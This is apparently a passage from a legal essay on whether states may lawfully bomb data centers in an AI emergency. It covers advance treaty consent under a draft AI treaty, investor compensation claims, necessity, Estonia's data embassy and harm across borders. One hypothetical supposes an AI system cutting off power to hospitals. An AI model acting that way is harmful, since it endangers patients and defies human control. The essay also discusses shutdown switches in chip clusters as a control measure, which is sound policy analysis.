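A government facing an AI emergency might have no time to draft a careful request, or might have stopped functioning. States could instead consent in advance, by treaty, to foreign strikes on data centers in their territory. Erika de Wet's book *Military Assistance on Request and the Use of Force* (2020) covers the law on invited force, including this kind of advance consent.

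Article XII of the MIRI draft comes close to advance consent. It authorizes any party to act against prohibited projects, including those in another party's territory, and the parties agree not to treat such actions as aggression or to retaliate. *Article XII*, the version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is firmer, stating that parties "shall not" regard measured actions as provocative.

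This would probably not be enough to make a strike lawful. Consent must be clear and cover the particular act, but the draft does not identify any site, and it lets the attacking state judge the evidence for itself, with the Executive Council reviewing the strike only afterwards. The drafters also rely on self-defence and do not describe the article as an invitation, and a promise not to retaliate is not necessarily permission to attack. Clearer drafting could solve the problem of consent, but it could not lower the protection of the people inside. Under the draft, states are to minimize harm to civilians "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements", which is far weaker than the rule that lethal force must be a last resort.

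States have sometimes agreed in advance to the use of force to protect a particular facility. When the US Senate approved the 1977 treaty on the neutrality of the Panama Canal, it added a condition that allowed the United States to use military force in Panama to reopen the canal if it closed. This angered Panamanians so much that the Senate added a statement that the United States would have no right to intervene in Panama's internal affairs. The two provisions are hard to reconcile if Panama's own government closes the canal.

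A more recent example is the African Union, whose founding treaty gives it the right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, if the assembly of heads of state decides to do so. In December 2015 its Peace and Security Council authorized 5,000 troops for Burundi and threatened to use that right if the government refused them. Burundi's government said it would treat the troops as invaders, and in January 2016 African leaders decided not to send them without its agreement. Burundi was still bound by the treaty, but in practice the other members did not treat its ratification as a substitute for present consent.

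Treaties bind the state, so an AI treaty would still bind a country after an election brought in a new government. Under the MIRI draft, the new government could withdraw if extraordinary events had jeopardized the country's supreme interests, but it would have to give 12 months' notice and remove its large chip clusters or make them unusable within that time.

It is harder to say whether the government could refuse a particular strike during those 12 months. If the treaty's terms decide the matter, a refusal has no effect until the notice period ends. The other parties could then rely on advance consent, which is the reason for obtaining it. But if a state cannot bind itself to accept force after it changes its mind, as Graham's manual implies, the government could withdraw its consent immediately. Withdrawing might break the treaty, and the other parties could respond with sanctions, but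 they could no longer rely on the government's consent to bomb the data center.

The second view is better. A strike after the government has said no is a use of force against that state, even if an earlier government agreed to it in advance. This means that advance consent would fail when it was needed most, since a government that had come to sympathize with the company could revoke it. The other parties could still go to the Security Council, or claim self-defence if the facts supported it. Advance consent would remain useful if the government had collapsed or could not be reached, because nobody would then have withdrawn it.

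Under the MIRI draft, a state that has left the treaty "remains subject to Protective Actions" if it tries to build superintelligence. A treaty cannot impose obligations on a state that is no longer a party to it, so this provision could not count as that state's consent. Scher and colleagues cite the sanctions on North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but the Security Council imposed those under the UN Charter, which still bound North Korea.

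Scher and colleagues also mention a way to make withdrawal of consent matter less. The United States and China could install switches in each other's chip clusters that would let either country permanently turn off the other's machines. A state that used such a switch after the host withdrew consent might still violate the host's sovereignty, but it would not have to send an aircraft or kill anyone.

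## Rights of owners and other states that consent cannot waive

Under Article 20, consent removes the wrongfulness of an act only "in relation to" the state that gave it. The International Law Commission illustrated this limit with a customs union that Germany and Austria planned in 1931. Germany had promised all the parties to the Treaty of Versailles that it would respect Austria's independence, so Austria's consent could not have made the union lawful in relation to the other parties.

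A government that invites a strike on a data center also consents only on behalf of its own state. The building may belong to a foreign company and serve customers in dozens of countries. Another government may keep official records on its servers, and smoke or a loss of service may affect people across the border. The host's consent does not settle these parties' complaints, even if nobody dies.

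### The shrimp farm at Batticaloa

A foreign owner's best remedy is usually a claim under an investment treaty, in which two states promise to protect each other's investors and allow them to take the host state to arbitration. The closest case is *Asian Agricultural Products Ltd. (AAPL) v. Republic of Sri Lanka* (1990), the first arbitration at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID) that an investor brought on the basis of a treaty alone.

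AAPL, a Hong Kong company, said it owned 48.2% of Serendib Seafoods, a Sri Lankan company with a shrimp farm near Batticaloa. So many Tamil Tiger rebels had moved into the district that the government had practically lost control of it. On 28 January 1987 Sri Lankan security forces attacked to retake the area. The fighting and its aftermath destroyed the farm's buildings and shrimp crop, and AAPL alleged that the security forces had killed 21 of the staff.

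AAPL blamed the security forces for the destruction, while Sri Lanka blamed rebel mortar fire. The tribunal found that neither side had proved its account. AAPL also argued that the treaty's promise of "full protection and security" made Sri Lanka liable for the loss whoever had caused it. The tribunal rejected this argument and required only due diligence, meaning the reasonable precautions a well-run government would take in the same circumstances.

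Sri Lanka had not met that standard. Serendib's managing director had repeatedly offered to remove any employee the security forces distrusted. He met the area's coordinating officer eleven days before the attack, and the officer raised no concerns. The tribunal held that the government should have used this "peaceful available high level channel of communication" to get suspects off the farm before sending in troops.

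AAPL claimed $8,067,368 and won $460,000, plus interest at 10% a year. The tribunal based the award on the value of AAPL's shares, which it calculated from Serendib's tangible assets. It allowed nothing for goodwill or future profits, because the farm had been producing for less than a year and had only just sent its first two shipments to Japan. One of the three arbitrators dissented.

A government that bombed a data center when police could have turned off the computers would find it even harder to show due diligence. The owner could recover the value of the building and its chips, which might be very large. But its expected profits from an AI system still in training would probably be too speculative to recover, as the shrimp farm's were.

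### War-loss clauses and a borrowed air force

Many investment treaties also contain clauses on war losses. Schreuer's *The Protection of Investments in Armed Conflicts* describes two kinds. A basic clause only requires the host to treat the investor no worse than any citizens or other foreigners it compensates. An extended clause also entitles the investor to compensation if the host's "forces or authorities" requisition the investor's property, or destroy it when the situation does not require this. Both kinds cover war and usually riots and national emergencies, but a strike on a company that had merely defied a regulator might not be covered.

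It is doubtful whether an invited air force counts as the host's forces. Aceris Law, an arbitration firm, reads extended clauses as excluding damage by foreign military forces. Under Article 6 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state is responsible for a foreign unit placed at its disposal as if the unit were its own. But the commentary requires the unit to be under the host's exclusive direction and control, and an air force that takes orders from its own capital is not.

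The owner could reply that the host's "authorities" destroyed the building by choosing the target and asking for the strike. This reading is more sensible because otherwise a government could avoid paying by having another state carry out the strike. But tribunals have read these clauses narrowly. In *AMT v. Zaire* (1997), men in army uniform had looted a company's property, and the tribunal held that they had acted as individuals, not as Zaire's "forces".

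The company still won, because Zaire had done nothing to protect its property. The duty of protection is probably also the better claim against a host that invites a strike. Schreuer cites a 2008 award against Tanzania which held that the duty covers harm by the state's own organs as well as harm it fails to prevent. The host's written request would also prove who was behind the destruction, which AAPL could not do.

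In one such claim, Toto, an Italian company building a highway in Lebanon, complained that the government had failed to remove Syrian troops from the site. In 2009 the tribunal accepted provisionally that this could breach the duty of protection if Toto proved it. The final award found no breach (Brawn, 2012, *Lebanon Toto Costruzioni v Lebanon ICSID Case ARB/07/12 Award*). This complaint was about inaction, however, and a host that asks for an air strike does much more than fail to act.

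The owner would normally have no treaty claim against the state that dropped the bombs. Investment treaties protect investments in the territory of the state being sued, and the data center is in the host's territory. The host could therefore have to pay for all the damage even though the other state caused it.

### Paying for a lawful strike

Some rules, such as the duty of protection, forbid the destruction, and compensation is the remedy for breaking them. Other rules allow the host state to act but require it to pay. Under an extended war clause, for example, the host state must pay for property it requisitions even if it had a pressing military need for it. The law firm LALIVE (2022) also describes clauses that promise adequate compensation for any war loss. *Opening Pandora's Box* (Koen 2023) discusses a case in which an investor relied on such a clause against Syria without having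 to prove fault.

Most investment treaties let a state expropriate property for a public purpose, without discrimination and with compensation. A government could therefore pass a law taking over a data center, pay the owner and let the foreign state destroy the building, which the government would then own. That could satisfy the treaty, but it would not address the rights of the staff or of other states whose property was inside.

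Some treaties have security exceptions that may remove the duty to compensate investors. The treaty between Argentina and the United States, for instance, does not prevent measures "necessary" for public order or essential security interests. While that exception applies, the investor loses the treaty's protection. A strike would be hard to justify as necessary if cutting the power would have worked. But newer American treaties cover whatever the state itself "considers necessary", which leaves a tribunal much less to review. The Energy Charter Treaty also has a security exception but still requires compensation for requisition and unnecessary destruction.

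A host without such an exception could plead necessity under general international law. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, the act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It must also not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed. A state that contributed to the emergency cannot use the defence. Bombing a company for ignoring an order would fail this test, but bombing an evacuated building to stop an AI system that was cutting off power to hospitals might pass if nobody could isolate the site.

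In March 1967 the *Torrey Canyon*, a privately owned, Liberian-registered tanker, ran aground off Cornwall and began spilling oil. After other efforts had failed, and with nobody left on board, British aircraft bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. No state protested. Article 27 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility leaves open whether a state that successfully pleads necessity must still compensate for material loss.

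### What the owner loses by breaking the law

The *Torrey Canyon*'s owners paid Britain and France £3 million for the pollution. A company whose AI system caused an emergency could face similar claims, which might exceed the value of its data center.

An injured party's defiance would reduce its own claim but would not make an unlawful strike lawful. Under Article 39 of the International Law Commission's articles, a tribunal setting reparation takes into account how far the injured party contributed to its loss, deliberately or through negligence. The Commission noted that tribunals have rarely applied the broader "clean hands" doctrine, under which a claimant's own misconduct can bar its claim.

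Ecuador lost a case of this kind in 2012. It had terminated an oil contract with Occidental, an American company, because Occidental had transferred part of its interest without the required ministerial approval. The tribunal found the termination disproportionate but cut the damages by 25% because of Occidental's conduct. A company that had ignored an order to shut down a dangerous system could expect a larger cut, especially if it had been clearly warned of the consequences.

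Sri Lanka had also accused Serendib's managers of helping the Tigers. The tribunal replied that the government should then have investigated them in court or removed them from the farm. A government that suspects a data center's managers of a crime would have to do the same. If the company had built the data center illegally, it might not be protected at all, because many treaties cover only investments made in accordance with the host's law. Tribunals usually apply that condition to how the investment began, so a lawfully built data center would not lose its protection merely because the company later broke the law.

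### The home state and the right to property

If there is no investment treaty, a company's state of nationality can bring a claim on its behalf (diplomatic protection). The company must normally have tried the local courts first. In 1970 the ICJ held that Belgium could not claim for the Belgian shareholders of Barcelona Traction, a Canadian company with a power business in Spain, because the right to claim for a company belongs to the company's own state.

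That rule would defeat many claims over data centers, because a foreign parent company may own the site through a local subsidiary. The parent's home state could not ordinarily claim for damage to the subsidiary. AAPL avoided the problem because the treaty it relied on protected its shares in a Sri Lankan company.

Once an investor and the host state have agreed to ICSID arbitration, the investor's home state may not bring its own claim over the dispute unless the host fails to comply with the award. This restriction does not cover a claim against the state that carried out the bombing. If the owner sued that state in the state's own courts, they might refuse to hear the case. American missiles destroyed a private pharmaceutical factory in Sudan in 1998, and in 2010 an American appeals court refused to hear the owner's claims because they raised a political question.

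Human rights law gives the owner a separate claim, even if the owner is a company from the host state. The European Convention on Human Rights protects the property of companies as well as individuals. A state may interfere with property only under its own law and in the public interest. It must also balance that interest fairly against the owner's rights, which usually means paying compensation if it takes the property. If the prime minister had no legal power to order the destruction of a business, the strike would violate the owner's rights even if the government offered full compensation.

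Other human rights treaties give owners weaker protection. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights contains no right to property. The American Convention on Human Rights protects property, but in 2016 the Inter-American Court held that companies have no rights of their own under it. Shareholders may still complain about harm to their own rights.

A government might try to avoid these claims by requiring companies to agree in their operating licences that the government may destroy a site in an emergency. The owner could probably accept some risk to its own building in a licence, but could not waive its employees' right to life. The Commission notes that people cannot waive their rights under human rights treaties, although their free consent may affect how a right applies.

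### Estonia's servers in Luxembourg

Estonia keeps backups of official data in a "data embassy" in Luxembourg. According to e-Estonia (2020), the planned backups covered ten datasets, including court files and the land and population registers. Monaco opened a similar site there in July 2021, according to the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*.

The site is not legally an embassy. Estonia was unsure whether the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations would protect a rack of servers and, as Laura Kask says in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to find out. Estonia and Luxembourg signed their own agreement on 20 June 2017. The bill to approve it, the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation du „Agreement between the Grand Duchy“* (2017), states that the agreement's immunities resemble those of a diplomatic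 mission but that the Vienna Convention does not apply.

Under the agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg, the premises are inviolable, and no Luxembourg official may enter without Estonia's approval. The equipment is Estonian property, immune from legal process, and the data count as Estonia's archives, which nobody may search or seize. Luxembourg must protect the premises from damage to the same standard as its own.

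Suppose a defiant AI company rented space in the same building and Luxembourg asked an ally to bomb it. Luxembourg could give up its own objection to the ally's aircraft, but the servers and archives belong to Estonia, and only Estonia can agree to their destruction. Inviting the strike would break Luxembourg's promise to protect them.

The agreement's emergency clause does not permit Luxembourg to destroy what it promised to protect. It presumes Estonia's approval only for entering the premises in case of fire or another danger that requires immediate protective measures. That would let in firefighters, and perhaps technicians who needed to disconnect a dangerous system. Ending the agreement first would not help Luxembourg either, because termination takes 24 months.

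Estonia's clearest claim would be against Luxembourg, and either state could take the dispute to three arbitrators. The ally did not sign the agreement, so it is not bound by it and would not be responsible under Article 16 of the Commission's articles for helping Luxembourg break it. Any claim against the ally would have to rely on the general rules that protect one state's property from another. It is unsettled whether bombing Estonia's servers in Luxembourg would also be a use of force against Estonia.

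The simplest solution is to ask Estonia. If the originals were safe at home, it might well agree, or ask for a few hours to copy or remove the data. But if an invader had destroyed the originals, the copies in Luxembourg might be all that remained of Estonia's land and population registers. There might also be no Estonian government able to answer, and Luxembourg could not take that silence as consent.

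A government that rents ordinary cloud storage abroad has no such agreement. It could argue that its data are state property and immune, but it would be relying on the rules that Estonia thought too uncertain. The host would be wise to find out which foreign governments use a building before consenting to an attack on it.

### Harm across borders

Bombers could reach Luxembourg only by crossing Belgium, France or Germany, and they would need permission from each state they crossed. Luxembourg's invitation would not authorize them to use another state's airspace.

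Neighbouring states also have a right not to suffer serious harm from activities on the host's territory. In 1941, the *Trail Smelter* tribunal held Canada responsible for damage that a smelter's fumes had caused to land in the United States. The ICJ held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate other states' rights. The host must therefore take reasonable care to prevent significant harm abroad. If a strike set fire to batteries and diesel fuel and the toxic smoke crossed a nearby border, the host could be responsible for requesting the strike and the intervening state for carrying it out.

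The rule less clearly covers lost computer services. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the outages after the Iranian strikes of March 2026 reached banks and payment platforms across the Gulf. The Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm through physical consequences, so they probably would not cover a bank abroad that lost a day's business. If a hospital abroad lost its patient records and people died, that country's government would have a much better argument, because the deaths would be physical harm that the host could have foreseen.

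Most foreign customers would have to rely on their contracts, because a cloud subscription would hardly count as an investment in the host state under an investment treaty. The operator might plead *force majeure*, a contract term that excuses a party when events beyond its control prevent it from performing. Hickey and colleagues stress that this defence depends on the exact wording of the term. An operator that had brought on the strike by ignoring a shutdown order would struggle to show that the strike was beyond its control, so its customers might recover damages from it even if they had no claim against either government.

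Warning other states beforehand would prevent some of this harm. The Commission's articles on cross-border harm require a state to notify other states without delay if an emergency may affect them, and to share the information it has. A government that keeps its request secret, as Pakistan did with the drone strikes, cannot tell a foreign hospital to move its records before the attack.
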